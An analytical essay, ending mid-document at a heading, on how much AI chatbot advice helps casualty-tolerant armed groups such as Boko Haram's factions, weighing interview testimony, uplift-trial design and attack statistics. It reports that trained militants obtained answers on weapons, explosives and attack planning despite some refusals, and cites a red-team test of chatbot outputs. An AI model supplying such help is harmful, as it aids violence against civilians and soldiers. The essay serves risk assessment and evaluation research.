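# Casualty tolerance, trial and error, and how much AI advice helps violent groups

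## The question and the argument behind it

Some armed groups keep practising a dangerous task even when the practice kills their own members. It is an open question whether such groups can turn vague advice from an AI chatbot into a working capability by using repeated attempts in place of the expertise they lack. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), commanders of a Nigerian jihadist faction consulted a chatbot about jumping motorcycles over the trenches around an army base. Eighteen fighters reportedly died in training, while eight mastered the jump.

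The faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), and its rival, Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), are the two main branches of the movement commonly called Boko Haram. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that conflict involving the movement has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million. Much of the public evidence on how the factions use AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members and published her study in July 2026.

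The question matters in practice because AI developers decide how to release and guard their models based partly on uplift trials, experiments in which some participants attempt a task with AI and similar participants attempt it without. The participants are volunteers, and the organizers make sure nobody gets hurt, so the results may not apply to a faction that lost eighteen riders in training.

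### Uplift and its counterfactual

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it, though usage varies considerably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change in performance from one model version to the next.

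ASIS International, an association of security professionals, defines uplift as an improvement in capabilities or outcomes without significantly increased resources. The trench case might not meet this definition, because trained fighters are also a resource and eighteen of them were lost in achieving the gain. The broader definition avoids this problem because it doesn't limit the resources used, but anyone who claims uplift under it has to state those resources along with the gain.

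Judging uplift also requires estimating what the group would have done without the AI, using whatever other help it had. A jihadist faction has considerable other help. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in a story eNCA published as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that jihadists had long drawn on the internet and on the expertise of foreign and local commanders. She considered step-by-step instruction and the chance to ask specific questions new. A former member said in the same story that the idea of jumping the trenches came from a film. ISWAP with a chatbot should therefore be compared with ISWAP without one but with the film, the web, its commanders and the same motorcycles.

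Counterfactuals change as AI spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned a task with a new model, Beam, and ten others planned it with an existing model, Kimi K3. This design can measure what Beam adds beyond Kimi K3, but not what either model adds beyond a search engine, so a null result would be compatible with both models helping a great deal. The guidelines for trials therefore recommend reporting every finding in a fixed form that states the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the counterfactual and the period of study.

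A group's use of AI does not imply uplift. The group can train its commanders to use chatbots, pay for subscriptions and consult the chatbots daily, and still do only what it would have done anyway. Juelich's interviews document use in detail, along with the former members' belief that it helped. But HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* points out that she did not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities and does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

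Good answers from a model do not amount to uplift either. The German broadcaster DW reported on a test in which researchers at Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests modelled on real terrorist cases. They found that 32% of the requests produced usable information. That figure describes the models' output and doesn't show whether a particular reader could have acted on it or found the same information elsewhere. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models, have the same limit because they usually involve no human user.

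*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) separates uplift from answer quality by comparing experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models working alone. Uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups of novices, while answer quality is the models' own score. These measures can differ widely when a task involves physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, found such a gap between models' benchmark performance and their actual usefulness to novices.

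### Losses and repeated attempts

Casualty tolerance is a group's willingness and ability to keep going while its own members die or suffer injury. Both matter because a group may be willing to lose people and still run out of them. Training losses are deaths and injuries among a group's own members during practice or preparation rather than combat. The eighteen riders count as training losses, but a suicide bomber who dies in an attack does not. A movement that can recruit suicide bombers may still be unable to absorb a series of fatal accidents in its own camps.

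Iteration means making repeated attempts and using each result to change the next attempt. Repetition alone is not enough. A model of cyber risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes volume uplift, which is the total number of attempts with AI (attempts per actor times the number of actors) divided by the total without AI. If AI lets the same attackers launch three times as many attacks, volume uplift is three, even if they learn nothing from one attack to the next.

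### The five premises

The argument that casualty tolerance increases the uplift from AI has five premises:

1. The group can bear losses in practice.
2. AI advice, even if vague, makes some attempts more promising.
3. Each attempt gives feedback that the group can read.
4. The lessons outlive the people who die.
5. The group would not have got there as well or as soon without AI.

If all five hold, then tests on cautious volunteers understate uplift for such groups.

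In rough outline, a chatbot gives a general account of how people perform some feat. The account leaves out much of the tacit knowledge that practitioners gain from experience and that written instructions do not fully convey, so the first attempts mostly fail, and some are fatal. The survivors and onlookers see which attempts came closest, adjust, and send the next person. Practice fills in the detail that the advice lacked. Advice too vague to help someone with a single attempt might therefore be enough for a group with thirty, provided it guides those attempts better than the group would have done unaided.

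The argument depends on every premise. If failures all look alike, the group learns nothing from the deaths and is only gambling. If the one rider who understood the approach speed dies on the next run, the group loses that knowledge and has to start again. Bad advice could also leave people worse off than their own guesses would have. This could happen even with harmless tasks. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had volunteers work with an early voice-and-video version of ChatGPT, whose instructions included pressing red buttons on equipment that had none (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

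Premises 1, 3 and 4 could all be true of a group that has never used a computer. Together they describe ordinary trial-and-error learning under unusually brutal conditions. Premise 2 introduces AI. Premise 5 adds the comparison, without which the argument would show only that a group used AI and then succeeded.

The conclusion depends on how trials are run. Romero-Severson and colleagues later ran a pilot study in which ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience each had up to two attempts at a harmless procedure, under observation and with an expert to help when they got stuck. No ethics board would approve a version in which participants might die. Such a trial therefore estimates how much AI helps someone who tries once or twice in safety. If advice helps more with each further attempt, the estimate will be too low for a group that tries many times and accepts casualties.

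### The rival claim

A group that can sustain many attempts may also need advice less, because if it tries every plausible approach, it may find a good one whether or not a chatbot points to it.

Both claims could be right, depending on the number of attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt has a 5% chance of success without AI advice and a 10% chance with it, and that attempts are independent, which leaves out learning for simplicity. For an actor who tries once, the advice adds five percentage points. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40% without advice and 65% with it, a gain of 25 points. Over a hundred attempts, both chances exceed 99%, so the gain is less than one point.

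At the far end, AI would still save the group time and lives. On the same assumptions, the group needs an average of twenty attempts to get its first success without advice and ten with it, so if every failure carries the same risk of death, advice cuts expected deaths by more than half. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." ASIS International also reports that the factions used AI to reduce their own casualties.

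The disagreement is over whether advice and losses are complements, each making the other more productive, or substitutes, so that a group with plenty of one needs less of the other. If they are substitutes, AI helps most the actors who cannot tolerate failure, and trials on cautious volunteers could overstate how much it would help a casualty-tolerant insurgency. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) makes a related point about states and groups with comparable resources. AI may improve their capabilities proportionally less because they can already do so much, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they have specialists and infrastructure to apply it.

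### Insurgencies, cells and lone attackers

How far either claim applies depends on the actor. An insurgency that holds territory can absorb more deaths. A Boko Haram field commander has around 400 fighters, according to ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, so eighteen deaths would be less than 5% of that commander's force. Such an insurgency can also practise in areas the state does not police. Its fighters can crash motorcycles repeatedly without hiding from neighbours, though they still have to worry about aircraft and informers. Both factions run their own police services. They also have AI teams of five to twenty people, according to ASIS International's summary, so the group's lessons need not depend on one person's memory.

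A small clandestine cell has no such room for failure. If one member of a five-person cell dies, the cell loses a fifth of its strength and perhaps the only person who knew how to do the job. Its members usually live among people who would notice an explosion or a string of injuries, so each practice run risks exposing the plot, and the cell may have to stop practising long before it runs out of willing members. Time can also be short. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites data on terrorism cases in the United States, one in five of which was planned within ten days, leaving little time to learn from failure.

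A single serious accident ends a lone attacker's project, and nobody is left to learn from it. Willingness to die in the attack does not help, because an attacker who dies while practising cannot try again. Working alone makes secrecy easier in one respect, since no accomplice can inform on the plan, but it also means nobody else can see what went wrong in an attempt and correct it. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting from AI but to be held back by limits in their own expertise and physical execution, whereas organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure to turn information into operations.

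Existing tests tend to model attackers who work alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their volunteers apart because they had lone or mostly isolated individuals in mind, and they noted that a threat model based on groups would need a different design. Company policies are vaguer. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies and found mostly labels for skill and resources, such as "novice" or "well-resourced". The closest any policy comes to describing persistence under loss is G42's reference to "a determined actor". Zhang proposes that evaluators specify six attributes of an attacker, including the group's size and structure and its time horizon, because larger groups can keep operating after failures and patient ones can learn from them. The six attributes do not include willingness to lose members.

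## What former Boko Haram members said about AI and training

The account of eighteen riders dying in practice comes from Juelich's study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, which was published on 10 July 2026 and takes its title from a former commander's words. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that before the study, outsiders mostly inferred how such movements used AI from traces in internet forums and Telegram groups. They concluded that the groups used it largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. These traces overrepresented propaganda, because it is the part of a group's work that the group puts online. Juelich went to northeast Nigeria and asked former members.

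### The interviews

Her 27 interviewees were all former members, drawn from both factions. ADF Magazine, which covers African military affairs, reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. These were sensible people to ask because commanders and specialists were the ones who handled the AI, but their accounts are a poorer guide to what the average fighter saw of it.

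Juelich has studied the movement for almost a decade, and she told France 24 that getting people to open up still took a lot of trust-building. She probably reached many of them through contacts from those years. Nobody could draw a random sample of a clandestine movement, so although the interviews can show that something happened, if the witnesses were in a position to know, they can't show how common it was. If 20 of the 27 interviewees had used a chatbot, that wouldn't mean three quarters of the movement's commanders had.

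She held 57 interviews, about two per person on average. Repeat interviews let a researcher check whether a story stays the same and ask about gaps in it.

Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 places the most recent in mid-2025. The Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. This fits *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), which reports that Juelich conducted them over the year before publication.

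The later interview dates are more likely. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they could not have spoken as former members in 2023. The earlier dates also match the period the interviewees described. The AFP story in eNCA says the study covers AI use from 2023 through 2024, with one former militant able to describe use in 2025, and Chow dates the latest reported use to mid-2025. Small Wars Journal and France 24 seem to have mistaken the dates of the events for the dates of the interviews. If so, Juelich interviewed people in 2025 and 2026 about events that had mostly happened one to three years earlier.

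ASIS International dates the factions' AI use mainly to 2024, so the testimony is mostly about models far weaker than those of late 2026. Juelich told Chow that the stakes had risen since then because models were becoming much more capable.

### The AI units and their trainers

Former members of both factions described specialist AI units that worked behind the front line. According to HSToday, unit members questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to the Islamic State.

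The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the groups staffed the units with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. An experienced engineer can do more with a vague answer than a novice can, and can also spot a wrong one. So if AI advice helped the factions a great deal, the reason might be the expertise of the people reading it rather than their willingness to lose fighters.

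Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives came to the camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders in AI. HSToday reports that one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander told Juelich that dozens of members gathered around a big screen at a workshop in 2023 or 2024, where he saw the OpenAI logo for the first time. The members called the trainers "the white guys". Chow says the trainers were probably members of the wider Islamic State network. ASIS International adds that ISWAP received some of its training online.

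JAS members also reported training, but through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks other Islamic State affiliates have probably received similar training, because the organisation runs its provinces as a network and passes technical skills between them. This is an inference, since all her interviewees had belonged to Boko Haram.

Trained users obtained some answers on weapons, explosives and attack planning even though the chatbots refused some of their requests.

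Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who consulted the chatbot and sent back the answer. Small Wars Journal reports that leaders limited access to certain ranks to keep oversight.

This arrangement affects how well a group can learn from its failures. A rider who crashed, or saw someone else crash, could not describe it to the chatbot directly. He had to tell a superior, who described it to the chatbot and relayed the reply to people who might never see the original. Each step could lose detail, and in a physical task those details may determine whether an attempt succeeds or kills the rider. One advantage is that the unit would still know what it had asked and learned after a rider died, though it could lose his sense of how to land a jump if nobody else had acquired it.

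Former members said the factions used AI before attacks to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and refine explosive devices. During attacks they asked it about tactical adjustments, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong and suggest improvements. These reviews are the closest thing in the testimony to iteration with AI, but they followed attacks. Reviews after each practice run would be stronger evidence that AI helps a group learn from training losses.

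### The trench episode

ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a Nigerian military base, probably in 2024, but the trenches around it stopped them.

"We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," a former member told Juelich, and he said the group then used AI to learn how to do it. According to the AI Incident Database, commanders consulted the chatbot. They may not have had to get past a refusal, because someone planning a stunt might ask the same thing. Juelich acknowledged to AFP that some of the group's requests, like this one, were not necessarily nefarious.

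Fighters then practised the jump. Eighteen reportedly died in training, and eight mastered it. "The next time we attacked, we could jump," the former member said. Riders reportedly cleared the trenches in a later assault.

The group therefore lost an average of 2.25 fighters for each rider it trained (18 divided by 8). This figure doesn't depend on how many people took part. But fewer fighters might have died training the next rider if the group had worked out the technique by then, or more if the best riders had gone first.

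The published accounts of the episode do not give the total number of trainees, so the share who died is unknown. The 18 deaths would be 69% of the trainees if the 26 known trainees were the only ones. The rate would be lower if others tried and gave up, or crashed and survived without learning the jump. It would be 45% with 40 trainees, 30% with 60, and 18% with 100.

The total may have been higher than 26. Motorcycle crashes usually injure more people than they kill, so a programme with eighteen deaths probably also left many injured survivors, and it is unlikely that all of them went on to master the jump. Poor medical care would narrow the gap between injuries and deaths, because injuries that a hospital could treat may be fatal in a camp. The death toll may also be wrong.

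Even a reliable death rate would not show how many practice jumps the trainees made. Eighteen deaths would mean that 9% of jumps were fatal if they made 200 in total, but 36% if they made 50. The argument about repeated attempts depends on how many attempts the group could sustain, which can't be worked out from the number of deaths alone.

The order of the deaths also matters. If fifteen of the eighteen died before anybody succeeded, and most riders succeeded after that, it would look like the group was learning from its failures. If deaths and successes were evenly mixed throughout, the practice may only have sorted good or lucky riders from the rest. The totals would be the same in both cases, with eighteen dead and eight trained. In the reported sequence, commanders consulted the chatbot before the practice, and there is no mention of them going back to it between crashes. On that version,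 AI provided a starting point and the riders relied on trial and error for the rest.

All of this seems to rest on one man's account. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* identifies him as a former ISWAP commander called Munzir. The database lists two reports of the incident, but the second is a New York Times article that draws on Juelich's testimony, so it is not independent confirmation. A commander might well know how many of his faction's fighters had died in training, but he might also be repeating a number he heard from someone else.

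A Nigerian news report from the time partly corroborates this account. It describes an ISWAP motorcycle assault on Kukawa, a town in the northeast, in which the attackers crossed defensive trenches. The database's editors found the report, judged it a close match, and provisionally dated the incident to 25 November 2024. They acknowledge that they inferred the day from the report, because Juelich's study gives no precise date within 2024, and that the report does not mention AI.

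The news report doesn't mention AI, but that is only weak evidence against the testimony, because a journalist covering an attack would have no way of knowing what the attackers had asked a chatbot months before. If the report describes the same attack, it supports the end of the story, in which motorcycles got over trenches, but it doesn't confirm the eighteen deaths or the chatbot's role. The editors found the report by looking for an attack that resembled the testimony, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if the witness had given the date.

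The news report also gives reason to doubt what the training achieved. In its headline, Babagana Zulum, the governor of Borno State, praises the army for the "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram at Kukawa. Governors have an interest in announcing victories, so the claim may be exaggerated. But if this was the assault that the riders trained for, the group may have lost eighteen people to get across a trench and then been defeated anyway.

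### Testimony about avoiding losses

The trench episode suggests that the group was willing to keep practising while people died. Other former members talked about AI as a way to stop losing people. One fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" but that AI "gives you accuracy". In his view, a group with AI needs less trial and error, which would make AI advice a substitute for accepting losses rather than a complement to it.

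Both descriptions may be accurate, since AI may have removed trial and error from some tasks while leaving plenty of it in others. A fighter who wants to know what a piece of captured equipment is doesn't need to experiment if he gets a correct answer, but a rider still has to learn to jump a trench by trying it, however good the explanation.

In a second account, a former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men on an attack "because we had a lot of strength" and that 60 of them died. He said AI helped the group learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* attributes the lesson about smaller, better-coordinated units to a former ISWAP member, so the group appears to be the same faction that trained the riders.

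Sixty deaths out of 200 is a loss of 30%. If a unit of 20 lost every man, the group would lose only a third as many fighters. But sending fewer men does not by itself make an attack safer for each of them, since six deaths among 20 would also be a 30% loss. The former fighter described how many men the group sent, but the published quotation includes no casualty figures for the smaller attacks and doesn't indicate whether their targets were equally well defended. The 60 deaths also occurred in combat, so they are not training losses.

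The account shows that ISWAP's tolerance for casualties had limits. The faction kept fighting after losing 60 men in one attack, but it regarded the loss as a mistake to correct. Another former ISWAP member told Juelich that the group used AI to study tactics that could reduce casualties. Yet in roughly the same years, the faction let eighteen people die learning a stunt. It is unclear from the testimony whether its commanders thought the trench was worth those deaths, or expected far fewer when they started and carried on because they had already lost so many.

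In both stories the chatbot came in after a defeat. Sixty deaths are a strong reason to reconsider a tactic with or without AI.

### How far to trust the accounts

The factions' rules on access make it hard to work out what AI contributed, because most fighters never saw the chatbot's answers. They heard advice from a commander or a unit member and learned that it came from AI. If an engineer in the unit received a vague answer, corrected it from experience and passed it down, the fighter who received it might later say sincerely that the group got its instructions from AI. His testimony would be good evidence that the group used AI but poor evidence of what the AI contributed. The commanders and technical specialists among Juelich's interviewees were better placed to know, so it matters a great deal which interviewees made each claim.

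The interviewees' memories may also be unreliable. Someone recalling 2024 in 2025 or 2026 would probably remember that many people died in training, but might well misremember how many. The numbers in the account of the large attack are all round. Eighteen and eight sound more exact, but they could still be rumours. It would be even harder to recall what the group asked a chatbot and how much of the answer anyone used.

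Former members could also have reasons to exaggerate. Juelich found strong enthusiasm for AI inside the group, and leaders who had set up units and paid for subscriptions would have wanted to credit AI with successes. Interviewees who knew the researcher was interested in AI may have given it a larger part in their stories. A former commander might find it more comfortable to attribute an idea to AI than to himself. Interviewees who fear prosecution or revenge may instead leave out the worst of what they know. Such motives could affect any interviews with former fighters, so they are a reason to look for other evidence.

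The strongest corroboration within the study comes from former members of two rival factions, ISWAP and JAS. Members of both described AI units and outside training, and they named different trainers. It is hard to see why people from competing factions would invent such similar arrangements, so the units and the training are probably real. The trench episode and the switch from 200 fighters to 20 have no comparable support.

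Other researchers' findings broadly fit the interviews. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work on jihadist groups' use of AI had begun to uncover. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her research had also found terrorist organisations using AI mainly for practical operational help. Small Wars Journal cites an analysis by Broekaert and Webber, who examined documented terrorist plots and found that those involving commercial AI tools had increased significantly in 2025. Their analysis is useful because it is based on plots rather than former members' memories. These findings make it more believable that ISWAP commanders would take a practical problem to a chatbot, but they don't help establish how many riders died.

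The claims about results are the least well supported. Former members said their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, and they credited AI. They were better placed to notice these improvements than to identify the cause, and Juelich did not measure how much AI contributed.

Better evidence may exist that researchers cannot reach. Hersman pointed out that AI companies may have detected suspicious behaviour by users and intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, but that nobody has combined these with interviews like Juelich's. For the trench episode, a record of the conversation would show what the chatbot advised and whether the commanders consulted it again after the first crashes. A second witness from the training ground could say how many riders started.

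## How much of the change was due to AI

The fifth premise, that the group would not have got there as well or as soon without AI, is the hardest to test, because nobody can watch ISWAP go through 2024 again without chatbots. Four claims are easy to run together here:

1. The group consulted AI.
2. It followed the advice.
3. Its results improved.
4. Its results would have been worse without AI.

A group that has just failed usually changes several things at once, and it would have changed some of them without AI advice. So even when commanders ask an AI a question, fighters do what it recommends, and the next attack goes better, this doesn't establish the premise that the advice caused the improvement.

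Good advice may help a group even as its results decline, if the army is strengthening its bases at the same time and the results would have been worse without the advice. AI could also affect a group that ignores a chatbot's instructions, if commanders who were about to drop a plan carry on because the chatbot told them it was feasible.

### What the testimony supports

The public evidence is strongest on consultation, which former members of two rival factions described independently. It gets weaker with each further claim.

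| Account | Consulted AI | Followed the advice | Results improved | Worse without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping the trench | Yes, according to a former commander | Implied, but the advice is not public | Riders reportedly got across, but the assault may have failed | No direct evidence |
| Sending 20 fighters instead of 200 | Yes, according to a former fighter | Yes, by his account | No casualty figures for the smaller attacks | No direct evidence, and 60 deaths were a reason to change anyway |
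| More powerful explosives | Yes, according to former members | Yes, by their account | Yes, by their account, but without measurements | No direct evidence, and the group already had bomb-makers |
| Reviews after attacks | Yes, according to former members | Unknown | Unknown | No direct evidence |

The explosives are probably the strongest evidence of improvement, since fighters can see for themselves that a blast is bigger. But a former member quoted by HSToday said the group had "studied" its bombs as well as asking AI about them. The group's own study could have improved the bombs, so the bigger blast doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed.

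According to Small Wars Journal, Juelich's study suggests that AI may currently help only with attack planning and troubleshooting. Tests of chatbots' answers, like the one by Tech Against Terrorism, can't support any of the four claims about a real group.

### The trench without a chatbot

Without the chatbot, ISWAP's commanders would still have had the film, the motorcycles, a base they wanted to get into, and enough riders to keep practising after several had died. The group also had its own mechanics, according to Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*.

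Motorcycle assaults were not new either. The Islamic State's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had used motorcycles before ISWAP did (Zenn 2025, *ISWAP Raids in Northeastern Nigeria Upset Regional Status Quo*). Motorcycles suit flat ground and are easier than trucks to hide from aircraft. So ISWAP could have copied the use of motorcycles from its allies and the jump from the film.

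This precedent has limits. Riding a motorcycle up to a base is much easier than jumping a trench on one, and Zenn does not report that the Sahelian fighters made any jumps. Zenn also describes motorcycle units as uncharacteristic of ISWAP as late as May 2025. If few of its fighters had ridden in assaults by 2024, they had more to learn, and outside advice could have helped them more.

The group would probably have tried the jump without AI. It is less clear whether it would have succeeded, because the number of practice jumps and the order of the deaths are unknown. Eight riders mastered a physical skill through practice, which is how people have learned to jump motorcycles for generations. But without AI, the group might have lost thirty riders instead of eighteen, or given up after ten deaths.

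AI could have reduced deaths during practice by suggesting first jumps that were closer to workable than the ones the riders would have chosen themselves. To show this, someone would need to know what the group planned before it asked the AI and what it did afterwards. A mechanic or rider who remembered the original plan would be a useful witness. The advice would also have to be better than what the group could have learned from an online video or an experienced rider.

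AI might also have given the commanders confidence. A film is poor evidence that a stunt will work, since film-makers can hire professional riders and fake the result. A serious answer from a chatbot might have convinced commanders that ordinary fighters could do it. This would have made success more likely, but it could also have got more people killed, because commanders who believe in a plan have a reason to continue after the fifth or tenth death. AI would then have increased the group's tolerance for losses, even if its practical advice did not improve the group's skill. The best evidence would come from somebody who heard the commanders argue about whether to stop and could say whether anyone cited the chatbot.

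The remaining possibility is that AI helped ISWAP learn faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that the group learned to cross trenches in four months with AI and would have taken six without it. It would have gained the ability either way, so the uplift would be the two months, plus any lives saved in training. Two months could matter a great deal if the army was about to reinforce the base, but very little if the group had no assault planned in that time.

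The published accounts don't give the time between the failed assault and the successful jump, which would help to test this. As a rough comparison, ISWAP failed in a drone-supported raid on another base, Buni Gari, in December 2024 and raided it again with motorcycle units in May 2025, so the faction could return to a target with different methods in about four months. Zenn's account doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether the group adapted this fast without it.

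Graig Klein, the Leiden terrorism researcher, makes a larger claim for AI. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), he calls it a "force multiplier" that allows "trial and error without necessarily having to try". This is plausible for a plan that someone can criticise on paper, such as how many fighters to send. It fits the trench episode badly, because the group had a chatbot but still had to try things out, and eighteen people died.

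### The rise in ISWAP attacks

ISWAP became much more active soon after it adopted AI. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) records 20 ISWAP attacks in Nigeria in 2024 and 92 in 2025. The 2025 attacks killed 384 people. Vision of Humanity, the institute's website, presents these figures alongside Juelich's findings but does not estimate how many of the attacks were due to AI.

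| Attacks in Nigeria | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ISWAP | 20 | 92 |
| JAS (listed as Boko Haram) | 26 | 43 |
| All others, including unattributed | 74 | 36 |
| Total | 120 | 171 |

Part of the rise in ISWAP's recorded attacks may come from a change in how attacks were attributed. ISWAP's attacks rose by 72, but the national total rose by only 51, and attacks not attributed to either faction fell by 38. ISWAP may have carried out some of the 74 attacks not attributed to either faction in 2024. In the extreme case, if better attribution to ISWAP explained the whole fall of 38, its true 2024 figure would be 58, and its attacks would have risen by 59% rather than 360%. Something similar seems to have happened in neighbouring Niger, where the share of attacks with no named perpetrator fell from 66% to 42% in the same year.

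But at least part of the rise is real. By June 2025, Zenn had counted 22 ISWAP attacks since February on "supercamps", the large fortified bases where the Nigerian army has concentrated its forces since 2019. That is more than all the attacks the index records for ISWAP in 2024.

The timing fits poorly with an AI explanation. Former members dated most of the AI use they described to 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 the index recorded few ISWAP attacks. The effect could have been delayed, because a group might need a year to turn training into better operations. But nearly all of Juelich's interviewees had left the groups before the surge, so they could not describe how ISWAP planned the attacks in it.

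JAS also had an AI unit and outside training, but its attacks rose by 65%, from 26 to 43, while ISWAP's more than quadrupled. If AI was the main cause of ISWAP's rise, JAS must have gained much less from it, perhaps because ISWAP had better trainers or used the tools more. But the factions also differed in money, allies and territory, any of which could explain the gap instead.

The foreign trainers are the hardest factor to separate from AI. According to HSToday, Juelich thinks armed groups are passing on AI know-how through the channels they already used to share tactics and expertise in weapons and drones. A visitor who taught commanders to use a chatbot may also have taught them to plan a raid. The commanders who received the most AI training would then also have received the most other help, and a simple comparison would mistake the effects of that help for effects of AI.

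Drones arrived at about the same time. Zenn dates ISWAP's use of armed drones to at least December 2024 and reports that Nigerian forces lacked the jamming equipment to stop them. He infers that the group had stronger supply lines than analysts had thought and probably received money from the Islamic State's central leadership. But drones alone can't explain the surge. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites a count of only sixteen ISWAP drone incidents since 2014, ten of them attacks. The money and supply lines may have mattered more, since they would support every kind of attack.

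Captured weapons make it even harder to tell how much of the change was due to AI, because they accumulate. A successful raid supplies arms for the next one, so an early success from any cause can lead to several more. Former members said they asked AI about unfamiliar weapons they had seized. In such cases the group needed both the weapon and a way of learning to use it, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. One can only ask how soon the group's own gun specialists would have learned to use the weapon without AI.

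Nigeria's defences also had weaknesses. Zenn calls the supercamps well defended, but the lack of jammers was a real gap. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025), a report on ISWAP's resurgence, adds that Niger's withdrawal from the regional military task force had weakened coordination and that Nigeria's responses remained largely reactive. The Guardian places ISWAP's base assaults in a wider pattern of jihadist attacks on military bases across the region. Islamic State attacks in Niger also rose, from 12 to 33. This regional pattern suggests causes that were not specific to ISWAP, though AI could still be one of them, since Juelich suspects that other affiliates received AI training.

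The attack count is also a crude measure of capability. Raiding an undefended village takes far less skill than breaking into a base, but each counts as one attack. A group could double its total by choosing easier targets, without getting any better at fighting. Across Nigeria, 67% of the people killed in 2025 were civilians and 19% were soldiers.

The training reached selected commanders from across ISWAP's territory, so a researcher with the right records could better estimate its effect by comparing their attacks before and after with those of commanders who missed it. If attacks on similar bases improved only for the trained commanders, that would be evidence of an effect. It would not be conclusive, because ISWAP probably chose its more capable commanders for training, and the visitors may have taught them other things. The comparison would be more convincing if the improvements appeared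 mainly in tasks on which the commanders had consulted AI.

### Individual attackers and small cells

A plot by one person is simpler than an insurgency, and police can seize the suspect's devices. This makes it easier to prove that the suspect consulted an AI, but proving that the advice made a difference is still difficult.

In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an essay for the Hudson Institute, investigators found no imminent plot, but they did find ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The logs show that he consulted AI, but the essay does not report that he acted on any answer, and there was no attack that AI could have made more effective. Using ChatGPT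 may even have left him worse off, because the logs became evidence against him.

The 2026 mass school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, provides even less evidence about uplift. Broekaert and Clarke write that OpenAI failed to act appropriately on the shooter's flagged chat logs, which matters for how companies handle warnings. But they do not report that ChatGPT contributed anything to the planning or the attack, and someone who talks to a chatbot about violence can later carry out an attack without any help from it.

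A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 comes closer to practical use, although the suspects were a cell rather than one person. Asia Times reports that the car bomb killed eleven people and that Indian investigators filed charges in May 2026. The investigators allege that the cell employed an engineer who researched explosives using YouTube and ChatGPT. If they are right, the cell also had the engineer's own training to draw on. The published accounts don't show whether the bomb used anything from ChatGPT, or whether the engineer would have managed with YouTube alone.

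Broekaert and Clarke mention other extremists, including neo-Nazis, who successfully used chatbots to plan operations. The increase in AI-related plots that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025 is weak evidence that AI helps attackers, because such plots would probably have become more common even if AI were useless to them. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will too, just as more plotters carried mobile phones once phones became common. A rise in the total number of plots, or in the share that succeed, would be better evidence.

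Lone attackers may not be held back by a lack of information. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that they carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years, and that they were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. They often use simple methods that need little instruction. AI would help most with complicated plots, but those also depend most on practical skill.

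### How analysts judge the effect

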